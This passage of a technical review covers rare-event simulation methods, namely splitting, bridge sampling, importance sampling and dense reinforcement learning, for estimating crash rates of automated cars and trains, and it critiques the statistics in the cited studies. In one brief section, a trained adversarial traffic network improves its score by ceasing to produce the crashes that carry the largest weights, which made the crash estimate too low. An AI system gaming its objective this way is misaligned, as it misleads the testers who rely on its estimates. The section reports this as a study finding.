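OpenPilot is open-source driver-assistance software from Comma AI. It steers and controls speed on highways while a human driver supervises. Neural networks interpret the camera image, and a conventional optimiser plans the path. By 2019, customers had installed it in more than 4,500 vehicles and driven over 10 million miles with it.

Norden and colleagues, who worked for a testing company unconnected with Comma AI, ran the software in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In each run, the tested car drove for up to ten seconds on a one-kilometre stretch of highway with five other cars. The settings included the starting conditions, the other cars' behaviour and the weather. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, whether or not the cars touched.

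About one run in 10,000 failed. At 20 metres per second, a run covers 200 metres, so this is one failure in about 2,000 kilometres, or 1,250 miles. The reference value comes from 160,000 plain runs, which would contain about 16 failures at this rate, so its relative error is about 25 percent.

Norden and colleagues repeated the splitting seven times, with 450 initial runs each. For failures at the 0.1-second threshold, the variance of the splitting estimate was up to ten times lower than that of plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs. For events more common than about one in 1,000, plain Monte Carlo was more efficient.

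They then used the failures found by splitting to train a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a bell curve into a more complicated distribution. Unlike the diffusion models described earlier, it gives the exact probability density of each draw, so the tester can compute importance weights. Using the flow as the proposal distribution reduced the variance by a factor of about 100 compared with plain Monte Carlo. This comparison is fairer than the one for the lidar controller, because plain Monte Carlo received extra runs to match those used in splitting. But if splitting missed a failure mode, the flow would probably miss it too, and the tester couldn't detect this from the low variance.

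The simulated rate of one failure in 1,250 miles does not predict how often OpenPilot would fail on real roads. Over 10 million miles, it would imply about 8,000 dangerous events. But real drivers can take over, and Comma AI claimed in 2018 that they did so about once an hour, while 1,250 miles takes 28 hours at the simulated speed. The simulation also left out the system that monitors the driver's attention and the radar that most cars running OpenPilot have, which might have prevented some of the crashes.

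The failures formed four groups, each combining direct sunlight or rain with a small or large speed difference between the cars. Under the nominal distribution, a typical rain failure was twice as likely as a typical sunlight failure. In one sunlight crash, the perception network correctly gave a very uncertain position for the car ahead. The planner used this uncertainty poorly, relying on the average estimated position, which had shifted forward, and accelerated into the car. Norden and colleagues point out that neither component failed badly on its own, so separate tests would not have found the fault.

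### A chain of distributions that lean toward failure

Splitting treats all runs past a level alike and rejects the rest, however close they came. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace these hard levels with a gradual penalty:

n_k(x) = n(x) exp(−β_k · max(0, f(x) − γ))

Here x is the settings of a run, n(x) is their nominal probability, and γ is the failure threshold. Runs that fail keep their nominal probability, and the probability of any other run is reduced more the further it is from failure. The penalty strength β starts at zero, which gives the nominal distribution, and rises at each stage.

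Let Z_k be the sum of n_k(x) over all settings, so that Z₀ = 1. At the last stage K, failures still contribute exactly p to this sum, so they make up a share p/Z_K of the runs. The failure probability is therefore

p = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × share of final runs that fail

If there are eight ratios of 0.3 and 40 percent of the final runs fail, for example, p is about 0.000026.

Bridge sampling estimates each ratio from runs at both neighbouring stages:

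Z_k/Z_{k−1} = average of √(n_k/n_{k−1}) over runs from stage k−1, divided by average of √(n_{k−1}/n_k) over runs from stage k

Both averages contain the same sum of √(n_{k−1} n_k), divided by Z_{k−1} in one and Z_k in the other. Dividing one average by the other cancels the sum and leaves the ratio of the two Z values. The estimate is accurate as long as neighbouring distributions overlap well, so the algorithm uses the latest runs to choose each β to maintain that overlap.

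Sinha and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to move the runs from one stage to the next. It treats the settings as the position of a ball rolling through a landscape in which more probable settings lie lower. The penalty adds a slope toward failure. The method requires the rate at which f changes with each setting. If the simulator can't supply these rates, a surrogate model can approximate them.

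Narrow or curved failure regions slow the sampler down, so at each stage a normalizing flow learns to transform the current runs into something close to a round bell curve, which the sampler can move through more easily. The transformation also increases the overlap between neighbouring stages. Training the flow needs no extra simulations, but computing the transformed ratios needs a few.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the squared relative error is at most about 2KD/N, where D is larger when neighbouring distributions overlap poorly. The number of stages K grows only with log(1/p). The proof assumes many runs, each moving enough that its position no longer depends on where it started. It does not show that the estimate is unbiased for a limited number of runs, and a quotient of two averages generally has a small bias.

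### Tests on rockets and racing games

The experiments covered six problems. One was a two-dimensional mathematical function, and another was a neural network that drives a toy car up a hill. Two were rocket designs landing in gusty wind, where 100 numbers describe the gusts. The last two were learned drivers, AttentionAgentRacer and WorldModelRacer, in a racing game in which 24 numbers define the track. Every method had the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 runs depending on the problem. The table gives the typical relative error, which is the square root of the mean squared relative error over ten repetitions:

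| Problem | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Bridge sampling without flow | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical function | 0.0000036 | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Hill-climbing car | 0.000016 | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 0.000023 | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 0.00024 | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 0.000025 | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
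| WorldModelRacer | about 0.0000095 | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Neural bridge sampling did best on every problem. Without the flow, bridge sampling was almost as accurate for the first rocket but much less accurate for the hill-climbing car and the racing drivers.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo on the hill-climbing car, because the failure region is thin and strongly curved. Ten repetitions are too few to establish this. With at most 100,000 runs and a failure probability of 0.000016, plain Monte Carlo should have a relative error of at least 79 percent on average, so its 49 percent error in the table was probably luck. Splitting had an error of 74 percent and may have done about as well.

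The hill-climbing controller had already been formally proven to reach its target score from every starting position in a given range if the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, which the proof didn't cover, and the controller then failed about 16 times in a million runs.

For the racing drivers, the errors in the table include only the variation between repetitions. Sinha and colleagues considered the reference values too imprecise for measuring bias, because they come from 2 million runs with only about 50 failures for one driver and 19 for the other. A method that missed the same failures every time would therefore look more accurate than it is. This matters most for AttentionAgentRacer, which has two distinct failure modes.

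A driver fails in the game if its total reward is 150 or less, and both drivers average about 900. The results are therefore not crash rates, but they do show that the method works on neural networks that drive from images. They also illustrate why rare failures deserve a separate measurement, since one driver fails more than twice as often as the other even though their average rewards differ by less than 1 percent.

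### Splitting on traffic rules

Two studies from 2024 restart copies of a simulated run from partway through. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy use perception errors as the source of randomness. Their simulated car changes lanes to avoid an obstacle while two other vehicles move across. The car's planner is an optimiser, but its object detector is a neural network that works on lidar data. The simulator replaces the detector with a statistical model of its errors, trained on 65,500 entries from a real lidar dataset. At each of 40 timesteps, the model generates at random whether the detector misses an object and, if not, the error in the object's position.

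Innes and Ramamoorthy used four traffic rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, expressed in a formal language for statements about time. Each rule gives a margin that is positive while the car obeys the rule and negative once the car breaks it. For a rule that must always hold, the margin of a partial run is the smallest value so far. The algorithm stores these values, finds the timestep at which a surviving run first passed the current level, and restarts a copy from there with new perception errors.

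Each test began with 250 runs and discarded the safest 25 in every round. The table compares the results with reference values from 100,000 plain runs:

| Rule | Plain Monte Carlo, 100,000 runs | Splitting | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.0088 ± 0.0062 | 0.0000071 |
| Avoid unnecessary braking | 0.0020 | 0.0015 ± 0.0021 | 8 × 10⁻²² |
| Preserve traffic flow | 0.0036 | 0.0047 ± 0.0034 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
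| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.000048 | 0.00035 ± 0.0018 | 0 |

The cross-entropy method, which here used a neural network to alter the perception errors at every timestep, failed completely. For the traffic-flow rule, it produced more violations as training continued, but its estimate of the violation probability fell, which suggests that it had converged on a few very unlikely violations.

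The splitting averages are close to the reference values for the first three rules, but about seven times too high for the rarest. Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that splitting gives better estimates than plain Monte Carlo in fewer simulations. If the published spreads are standard deviations, they don't support that conclusion. For the safe-distance rule, splitting needs about 45 rounds and 1,100 restarted copies on top of the 250 initial runs. Ideally, the spread for splitting would be about 14 percent of the estimate, but the published spread is 70 percent. Plain Monte Carlo with only the 250 initial runs would have a spread of 0.0060, slightly less than the 0.0062 for splitting.

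Correlation between copies is a likely cause, because a copy shares everything before its restart with the original. Innes and Ramamoorthy also saw rounds in which every run had the same margin, so that the algorithm had nothing left to copy. This happened too often for the rarest rule when they discarded either too few or too many runs per round. (The spread for that rule is also puzzling. The table's caption gives five repetitions, but five estimates that cannot be negative can't have a standard deviation five times their average.)

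They cite *Fluctuation analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2016) for the theoretical result that the estimate converges as the number of runs grows. They note that this result does not bound the error for a fixed number of runs, which methods with efficiency certificates are meant to do.

### Two cars that choose the same lane

Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, fixed their levels in advance, so the simple argument for unbiasedness applies. In their scenario, two cars in the outer lanes of a three-lane road move into the middle lane at the same time. A standard formula, rather than a learned controller, steers both cars. Random disturbances to their positions make the copies diverge after each restart.

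Each car has six nested ellipses around it, and a run passes a level when the matching ellipses of the two cars touch. The smallest fits tightly around the car, so contact there counts as a collision. One of the cars can detect the other once they are close enough, and can return to its lane. Zaker and colleagues varied the size of the zone in which this happens. They averaged 100 repetitions of splitting with 100 runs each:

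| Zone size, relative to the smallest ellipse | Splitting | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 0.00019 | 0.00018 |
| 1.6275 | 0.000086 | 0.000079 |
| 1.6725 | 0.0000076 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 0.0000029 | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 0.00000054 | 0 |

The zone reaches only half a metre further ahead of the car in the last row than in the first, yet the estimated collision probability is about 350 times lower. An error of a few centimetres in the assumed detection range could therefore affect the estimate more than the sampling error, which Zaker and colleagues do not report.

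They present the zeros in the last column as evidence that splitting is more precise, but plain Monte Carlo confirms only the two largest splitting estimates, and its zero in the third row may contradict the third. The two non-zero plain values correspond to exactly 180 and 79 collisions in a million runs. If the third row also had a million plain runs, a probability of 0.0000076 would produce about eight collisions, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 2,000.

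## Trained background traffic and the Michigan test-track experiments

Early studies of steered traffic dealt with a single manoeuvre. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) studied human drivers who change lanes in front of an automated vehicle. They fitted probability distributions to recorded lane changes, shifted the distributions toward riskier lane changes, and used importance weights to convert the results into estimates for ordinary driving. They chose the shift with the cross-entropy method, having tuned it by hand in earlier work.

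A few numbers can describe one lane change, but describing a highway drive takes thousands because every surrounding car keeps making new choices. Researchers at the University of Michigan have extended importance sampling to this kind of continuous traffic, first in simulation and then with a real car on a test track.

### Why steering every car fails

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, start from a known limit on importance sampling. With N runs,

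squared relative error ≥ (e^D − 1)/N

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal distribution and the one in use. If the cars choose independently, D is a sum with one term for each steered choice. Suppose each term is 0.01. Steering eight cars for 100 timesteps means 800 choices, so D is 8, and a relative error of 10 percent takes at least 298,000 runs. With only ten steered choices, D is 0.1 and the minimum is about 11 runs.

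The saving occurs only if those ten choices largely determine whether a crash happens. Feng, Yan and colleagues prove that the other choices add a second term to the variance, which is small when those choices hardly affect the outcome. The proof assumes that the steered choices are independent of the rest. This is only roughly true in traffic, since drivers respond to each other, but the approximation affects only the predicted efficiency, and the estimate remains unbiased.

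They expect a few choices to suffice because crashes with one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5 percent of fatal injuries on US roads in 2018. But that figure includes single-vehicle crashes, and steering the surrounding traffic may do nothing to provoke those.

### One car at a critical moment

The nominal distribution comes from recordings of ordinary people driving instrumented cars in Michigan. The highway data contain 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes, all recorded in daylight on dry roads. Once a second, the simulator samples one of 33 manoeuvres for each car: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking. The probability of each manoeuvre matches how often drivers made it in similar situations.

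Before each choice, the software scores every manoeuvre u of every surrounding car in the current state s:

V(u) = n(u|s) × c(u|s)

Here n(u|s) is the nominal probability of the manoeuvre and c(u|s) is an estimate of the chance that it leads to a crash with the tested car. V is called the criticality. The software adds up V for each car and selects the car with the highest total. If no total is above a threshold, which can be zero, all cars follow the nominal distribution. Otherwise the moment counts as critical, and the selected car draws its manoeuvre from

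q(u|s) = ε n(u|s) + (1 − ε) V(u)/ΣV

The second term is the ideal steering rule with c in place of the true failure probability. The first term gives every nominal manoeuvre a nonzero probability, which makes the estimate unbiased.

The tester doesn't know how the tested car will react, so c has to come from a surrogate model of that car. Feng, Yan and colleagues used the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL, a standard formula for lane changes.

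Suppose a car in the next lane would normally cut in with probability 0.001, and the surrogate predicts that only a cut-in could cause a crash. With ε = 0.5, the steered car cuts in with probability 0.5005, and the run's importance weight is multiplied by 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002. If the car does anything else, the weight is multiplied by 2. The weight does not change for other cars or at uncritical moments.

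Critical moments were rare enough to keep the weights manageable in short tests. The steering applied to 6.5 of the 381 manoeuvres that nearby cars made per mile around one tested vehicle, and to 5.4 of 351 around another. A 400-metre test therefore contained fewer than two steered manoeuvres on average. At the same rate, a 25-kilometre trip would contain about 100, and a crash on a trip where none of the steered cars attacked would have a weight of about 2¹⁰⁰.

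### Results with the fixed rule

Feng, Yan and colleagues tested two simulated vehicles. One used the same type of driving formulas as the surrogate, and the other used a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning. Each test ended at a crash or after 400 metres. They counted the tests needed for a 90 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 30 percent, which requires about 30 crashes in plain Monte Carlo.

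| | Formula-driven car | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between crashes | 513,000 miles | 1.54 million miles |
| Tests needed, plain Monte Carlo | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Tests needed, steered traffic | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Reduction | about 500 times | about 6,000 times |

Steering reduced the number of tests needed more for the learned controller than for the other car, although the surrogate resembled the other car. About 4.6 percent of the learned controller's steered tests ended in a crash, compared with one in six million under the nominal distribution. On 500 processor cores, plain simulation of this controller took 65 hours, while steered simulation took between 4 and 17 seconds, depending on ε.

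The number of tests needed varies widely. When Feng, Yan and colleagues repeated the steered experiment ten times for each of three values of ε, the learned controller needed between 2,270 and 9,400 tests on average, far fewer than the 23,200 in the table. This variation suggests that a tester who stops as soon as the confidence interval narrows to the target may stop too early, because the interval can be too narrow until a crash with a large weight occurs.

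### Removing the moments that teach nothing

Under the fixed rule, the probability of an attack is about the same at every critical moment, regardless of how likely the attack is to cause a crash. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set this probability instead.

Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with the task because crashes are very rare, so almost all the adjustments that a policy-gradient method makes to the network come from moments unrelated to a crash. These adjustments cancel out on average, but in any one batch their noise swamps the few informative ones. Liu and Feng (2022) analyse this problem in general terms in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*.

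Dense reinforcement learning drops such moments from the training data. A state is uncritical if the expected outcome is the same value v whichever manoeuvre a the policy π chooses. The average adjustment from that state is then

Σ π(a|s) · v · ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s) = v ∇Σ π(a|s) = v ∇1 = 0

where ∇ is the rate of change with the network's parameters. The probabilities always add up to one, so their sum cannot change. Removing the state leaves the average adjustment as it was and takes away its noise.

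If adjustments are about the same size in all states, the variance falls at least in proportion to the share of states removed. Feng, Sun and colleagues consider this assumption valid early in training, when the network's values are still random. Without it, they prove only that the variance does not increase.

The method also connects each critical state directly to the next, skipping the uncritical states between them. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the tested car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes and caused the collision. Ordinary training has to pass the outcome back through the 28 uncritical timesteps in between, using value estimates that are mostly noise, whereas dense training passes it straight from the lane change to the cut-in.

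Liu and Feng point out that the data must include near misses as well as crashes, because the network has to learn which dangerous manoeuvres the tested car survives.

Feng, Sun and colleagues first tried the method to search for failures. The network controlled the eight nearest cars and earned a reward for each crash. Dropping uncritical states removed 99.3 percent of timesteps and 80.5 percent of runs entirely. The dense version, trained on the remaining data, learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

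The software identifies critical states by approximating the crash risk over about the next second. If it drops a state that mattered a little, training becomes less accurate, but the final weighted estimate remains unbiased.

### What the network controls

For estimating crash rates, the network outputs only the probability that the selected car makes its most dangerous manoeuvre. The criticality score still determines both the car and the manoeuvre. The remaining probability goes to the car's other manoeuvres in their nominal proportions. In these experiments the network learned only when to execute the manoeuvre, although the abstract describes traffic that also learns which manoeuvre to execute.

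This is still useful on long trips, because the network can lower the attack probability at an unpromising moment to, say, 0.01. A car that does not attack then multiplies the weight by at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Over 100 such moments, the weight grows by a factor of at most about 2.7, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ under the fixed rule with ε = 0.5. The network must keep the probability between 0.001 and 0.999, so every nominal manoeuvre remains possible.

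The reward comes directly from the variance of the estimate. A run without a crash earns zero, and a run τ that ends in a crash earns

−[n(τ)/q(τ)] × [n(τ)/b(τ)]

Here q is the proposal being trained, and the training runs come from b, a fixed proposal that attacks with probability 0.01. Averaging the reward over runs from b cancels b and leaves −Σ F(τ) n(τ)²/q(τ), where F(τ) is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The variance depends on q only through this sum, so raising the average reward lowers the variance.

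The training runs had to come from a fixed b. Feng, Sun and colleagues also tried letting the network generate its own. The network's crash rate rose during training, which looked like success, but the resulting estimate of the tested car's crash rate was too low. Every crash carries a penalty, so a network that generates its own data can improve its score by no longer producing the crashes with the largest weights. Those crashes then disappear from both the training data and the estimate. With a fixed b, they kept appearing, and the estimate agreed with plain Monte Carlo.

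### The comparison with plain simulation

Feng, Sun and colleagues tested highways of different lengths and a roundabout in Germany. A selection of their results shows the number of tests needed for the same precision of plus or minus 30 percent:

| Road | Plain Monte Carlo | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Highway, three lanes, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times |
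| Highway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

These reductions exclude the simulations used for training, which ran on 500 processor cores and collected 60,000 timesteps per iteration. However, a tester can reuse the trained traffic for several vehicles. Traffic trained against one simulated car gave an accurate estimate for a second car without retraining, about 1,000 times faster than plain Monte Carlo.

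The first row gives the strongest evidence that the weighted results are unbiased. Feng, Sun and colleagues ran 234 million plain tests and found a crash probability of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test, which corresponds to 37 crashes. In the trained traffic, 3.15 million tests produced about 10,000 crashes. After weighting, these results agreed with the plain tests, within the precision of the comparison, for each type of crash and for the speed difference at impact.

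The plain estimate is modestly precise, since it rests on 37 crashes and has a 90 percent interval of about ±27 percent. For a type of crash that occurred only four times, the interval is about ±80 percent. The trained traffic could therefore miss a tenth of all crashes, and we could not tell from this comparison.

Testing is most likely to miss crashes that the criticality score does not predict. Suppose the tested car has a fault that makes it brake hard for no reason, and a following car hits it in one test in 10 million. If the surrogate has no such fault, the score may rate the moment before the braking as uncritical. The traffic then drives normally, and the crash occurs only at its natural rate.

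In 91,000 tests, the chance of seeing this crash is about 0.9 percent. Most sets of 91,000 tests would therefore miss it and give an estimate of about 1.58 × 10⁻⁷, although the true crash probability is now 2.58 × 10⁻⁷. If the crash appeared, its weight of about 1 would raise the estimate to more than 40 times the true value. The estimate is still unbiased, as in the hairpin example.

Crashes that need unusual behaviour from two cars at once raise a milder version of the problem. The software steers at most one car at a time, so either the second car must make its unusual move by chance or the software must select it later.

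### A real car among virtual ones

For the physical experiments, Feng, Sun and colleagues used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. It drove on a four-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and on urban streets at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. All other traffic was virtual. A simulator tracked the car's position, moved virtual cars around it, and sent it their positions by radio with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The researchers counted a crash when the real car overlapped a virtual one.

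The setup suits importance sampling well because the simulator samples every action whose probability enters the weights, and the terms for the real car's behaviour cancel out.

| | Highway loop | Mcity |
|---|---|---|
| Tests driven | 156 | 117 |
| Plain tests needed for the same precision | 25 million | 21 million |
| Implied crashes per million tests | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Implied 90% interval | 0.8 to 1.6 | 1.0 to 1.9 |

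The last two rows follow from the numbers of plain tests, since an interval of plus or minus 30 percent takes about 30 crashes.

The upper end of the claimed acceleration of 10³ to 10⁵ times comes from these two experiments. No reduction in simulation exceeded 2,400 times. Feng, Sun and colleagues used simpler traffic on the tracks, based on randomised versions of the standard driving formulas, because the car would still have had to drive around 10,000 loops with the data-based model. The figure of 10⁵ therefore applies to that simpler traffic, and there is no reason to expect it with the data-based model.

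If the stated precision is correct, at least 25 of the 156 highway tests and 24 of the 117 Mcity tests must have ended in a crash. These crashes are enough to estimate the contribution of common failure modes in the steered traffic. But a mode that appears in one steered test in 1,000 had an 86 percent chance of never appearing in the 156 highway tests.

The physical tests confirmed that the method works with a real vehicle, including its steering, brakes and communication delays, and that a practical number of tests can narrow the interval to the target. They did not test whether the car can detect other vehicles, because the driving software received the virtual cars' positions by radio, although the experimenters also drew those cars into the camera images. A precise satellite system supplied the car's own position.

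The tests also could not confirm that the track estimates are unbiased, because a reference estimate from ordinary testing would take 25 million laps of the highway loop, or 100 million kilometres. The claim that they are unbiased relies on the mathematics and on the earlier comparison in simulation, which used a different driving system and different traffic. How well any of this traffic represents real drivers is a separate question.

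### From research method to safety assessment

Later work by the group turns the method into a test that an outside body could apply to any vehicle. *TeraSim* (2025) describes the group's simulator, which adjusts the frequency of dangerous behaviour to match real accident rates and uses dense reinforcement learning to steer the traffic. The paper repeats the claim of a 10³ to 10⁵ times speed-up.

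In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a model of human error in which each simulated driver occasionally overlooks a neighbouring vehicle for a short time. They return to the 2021 criticality score to choose which car to steer, now using the calibrated model of human driving as the surrogate.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, the same authors tested Autoware.Universe, the current version of the software, in a simulated Mcity. They ran about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing, and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan.

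At this rate, crashes are not rare. Plain simulation of 10,000 miles would contain about 30, enough for an interval of plus or minus 30 percent. Steering the simulation toward crashes therefore saves relatively little. The same software would be good for testing whether steered estimates are unbiased, because getting a reference value from plain simulation takes little computation.

The crash rate is also around 6,000 times higher than the one on the highway loop in 2023, which was 1.2 crashes per million laps, or about 0.5 per million miles. The software version, the roads and the traffic model all changed between the studies, so the comparison does not show which of them caused the increase. With a difference this large, neither number can serve as the crash rate of Autoware in general.

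The laps also exposed specific faults, and these findings do not depend on the accuracy of the estimate:

- When another car slightly encroached on the tested car's path at a small roundabout, the software sometimes planned a new path and then froze. This happened only at particular relative positions. The developers fixed it after Liu, Wang and colleagues reported it.
- When the tested car had the right of way, it did not slow down for an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path, which led to several crashes.
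- The software ignored traffic lights when predicting other cars' movements. It stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light.

In the first and third cases, the car stopped. The crash rate does not include such failures unless another vehicle then hits the car.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also ran a separate test of basic driving skills, choosing scenarios to cover different levels of difficulty rather than to estimate a rate. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of 14. When a pedestrian crossed away from a marked crossing, it hit them in 79 percent of cases, a failure common enough to find without a rare-event method.

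On the real Mcity track, a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving passed all ten cases, five with a turning car and five with a child crossing the road. Dummies on low robotic platforms played the other road users, so the Tesla had to detect them with its own sensors. This fills a gap left by the 2023 experiments, but ten cases are too few to estimate the failure rate well. Even if the cases had been a random sample, a car that fails 25 percent of the time would pass ten in a row about 6 percent of the time.

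Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested the Lincoln on the track with Autoware.Universe and virtual traffic, again bypassing its perception software. The Lincoln crashed several times, once into a virtual car that ran a red light.

Other recent studies use adversarial traffic for different purposes. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* describes surrounding vehicles whose aggressiveness the tester can adjust to produce scenarios of graded difficulty. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) uses such traffic to train a driving policy. Compared with training on replayed scenarios alone, training on difficult but solvable scenarios lowered the crash rate from 18.7 to 14.8 percent in normal scenarios and from 40.3 to 33.3 percent in adversarial ones. Neither study repeats the Michigan crash-rate estimates. Feng, Sun and colleagues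 have published their source code and processed data, so an independent group could repeat the two-lane comparison with more plain runs, or with a tested car that has a deliberately hidden fault.

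## Trains: signalling models and learned obstacle detection

Railways are simpler to model than highways in one respect, because trains can't change lanes and the infrastructure along a line stays mostly the same from day to day. H, McD and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* that any automated system should be specific to a route, just as human drivers must learn a route before they drive it.

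Rail is harder than road because trains need long distances to stop. In *Results of automatically stabling a train*, Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026) calculate that a Dutch passenger train needs 20 metres to stop from 20 kilometres per hour and 247 metres from 80. With the same braking rate and one-second reaction delay, it would need about 580 metres from 125 kilometres per hour. A driver or camera often can't see that far, so trains rely on signalling to keep the track ahead clear of other trains. A separate protection system applies the brakes if a train goes faster or further than the signalling allows.

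A learned driving function can therefore make a serious mistake without causing a collision, as long as the protection system works. However, the protection system doesn't detect a person or a fallen tree on the track. A driver would normally watch for these, but at grade of automation 4 there is no driver or other staff aboard. Driverless metros largely avoid the problem with secured tracks and platform doors. On an open line, a driverless train needs an obstacle detector, which is usually its learned part.

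Railway standards express acceptable risk as a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, use a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for obstacle detection on slow freight trains. That is one missed obstacle in 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years of continuous running. A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would reach 10 million hours in two years. To compare a failure probability with this limit, multiply it by the number of occasions per hour on which the system has to work:

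hazard rate = demands per hour × probability of failure per demand

### Rare events in signalling models

Researchers first applied rare-event simulation to railways in studies of signalling, which follows explicit rules rather than a learned policy. The randomness in these simulations comes from lost radio messages and the timing of trains.

Zimmermann, in *Applied RESTART Estimation of General Reward Measures*, modelled level 3 of the European Train Control System. At this level, trains report their positions by radio and can follow each other without fixed track sections between them. The train in front sends a report every five seconds, and a control centre then sends the train behind permission to continue. Each of the two radio links loses 1.88 percent of messages, so about 3.7 percent of reports fail to produce a new permission. If no permission arrives before a deadline, the following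 train makes an emergency stop. For trains travelling at 300 kilometres per hour, the deadline is

t = (d − 3,000 m)/(83 m/s) − 5 s

where d is the distance between the fronts of the two trains. At 8,000 metres, the deadline is 55 seconds, so about ten reports in a row have to fail. Zimmermann gives a stop probability of about 10⁻¹² for this distance.

The model is a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as events occur. Tokens accumulate in one place while the train waits for a permission, and disappear when the permission arrives. Zimmermann used the number of tokens in that place to define the levels for splitting, and ran each simulation until it had produced at least 1,000 emergency stops. Without splitting, the same software produced none in an acceptable time. The levels were fixed in advance, so the simple argument for unbiasedness applies. But many of the stops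 come from copies of the same run, so the estimate is less precise than it would be with 1,000 independent stops.

An emergency stop is the safe response to lost messages, so this probability describes a financial risk rather than an accident risk. Zimmermann combined it with assumed fares and a cost of 200,000 euros per stop, and found that a distance of about 5,800 metres would be the most profitable.

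The model also assumes that messages are lost independently. Under that assumption, the chance that ten particular reports in a row all fail is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. But a one-minute failure of a radio mast would lose all ten. Even if such failures happened only once in 10,000 hours of running, they would cause almost all of the emergency stops, and the estimate would be far too low.

In *Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking*, Cappart, Limbree and colleagues studied an interlocking, the system that sets a station's signals and points and blocks conflicting routes. Its general software is the same everywhere, but engineers must write rules for each station, and a mistake in them can cause a collision. The test case was Braine-l'Alleud in Belgium, which has 32 routes and 12 sets of points.

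Cappart and colleagues inserted six types of error into the rules, one at a time, and simulated 100 days of random train arrivals for each. Every error led to at least one violation of the safety or availability requirements. They then tried splitting on one error, a missing condition for releasing part of a route. A run reached the first level when the interlocking set two conflicting routes at the same time, the second when only one track segment separated the trains, and the last when the trains collided.

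Both methods simulated 1,000 days in total. Splitting gave a collision probability of 93.9 percent per day, and plain Monte Carlo gave 93.94 percent. The agreement is a useful check on the splitting estimate, but the collision was not a rare event. It is also unclear whether splitting was faster. Cappart and colleagues report an average of 257 seconds for splitting and 1,320 seconds for plain Monte Carlo, but they divided the splitting test into ten experiments. If 257 seconds is the average for one experiment, splitting took almost twice as long as plain Monte Carlo. Splitting did produce a confidence interval half as wide.

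For an interlocking without known errors, Cappart and colleagues calculate that 26,492 simulated days, or about five days of computing, would be enough to estimate the probability of a violation to within one percentage point with 99 percent confidence. If no collision occurred in those days, an exact calculation would give a tighter upper limit on the collision probability of about 0.017 percent per day, or 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That limit is still 70 times the tolerable rate that Gleirscher and colleagues use for their obstacle detector. The simulations also left out train breakdowns and faulty sensors, which Cappart and colleagues suggest studying with splitting in future work.

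*Statistical model checking for rare-event in safety-critical system* (2015) uses machine learning to predict the probability of a rare event from fewer simulated runs than usual. The train controller itself is not learned. The case study is collision avoidance in communications-based train control, the radio signalling used on many metros. The model is a stochastic hybrid automaton, which combines continuous motion with random switches between modes such as driving and braking. The abstract calls the approach feasible and efficient but gives no probabilities. If the paper reports the learned prediction itself as the probability, that estimate has the same weakness as the learned values in accelerated policy evaluation.

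### Six camera channels and a voter

Gleirscher and colleagues assess an obstacle detector for driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 kilometres per hour. The hazard is that the detector reports a clear track when an obstacle is present.

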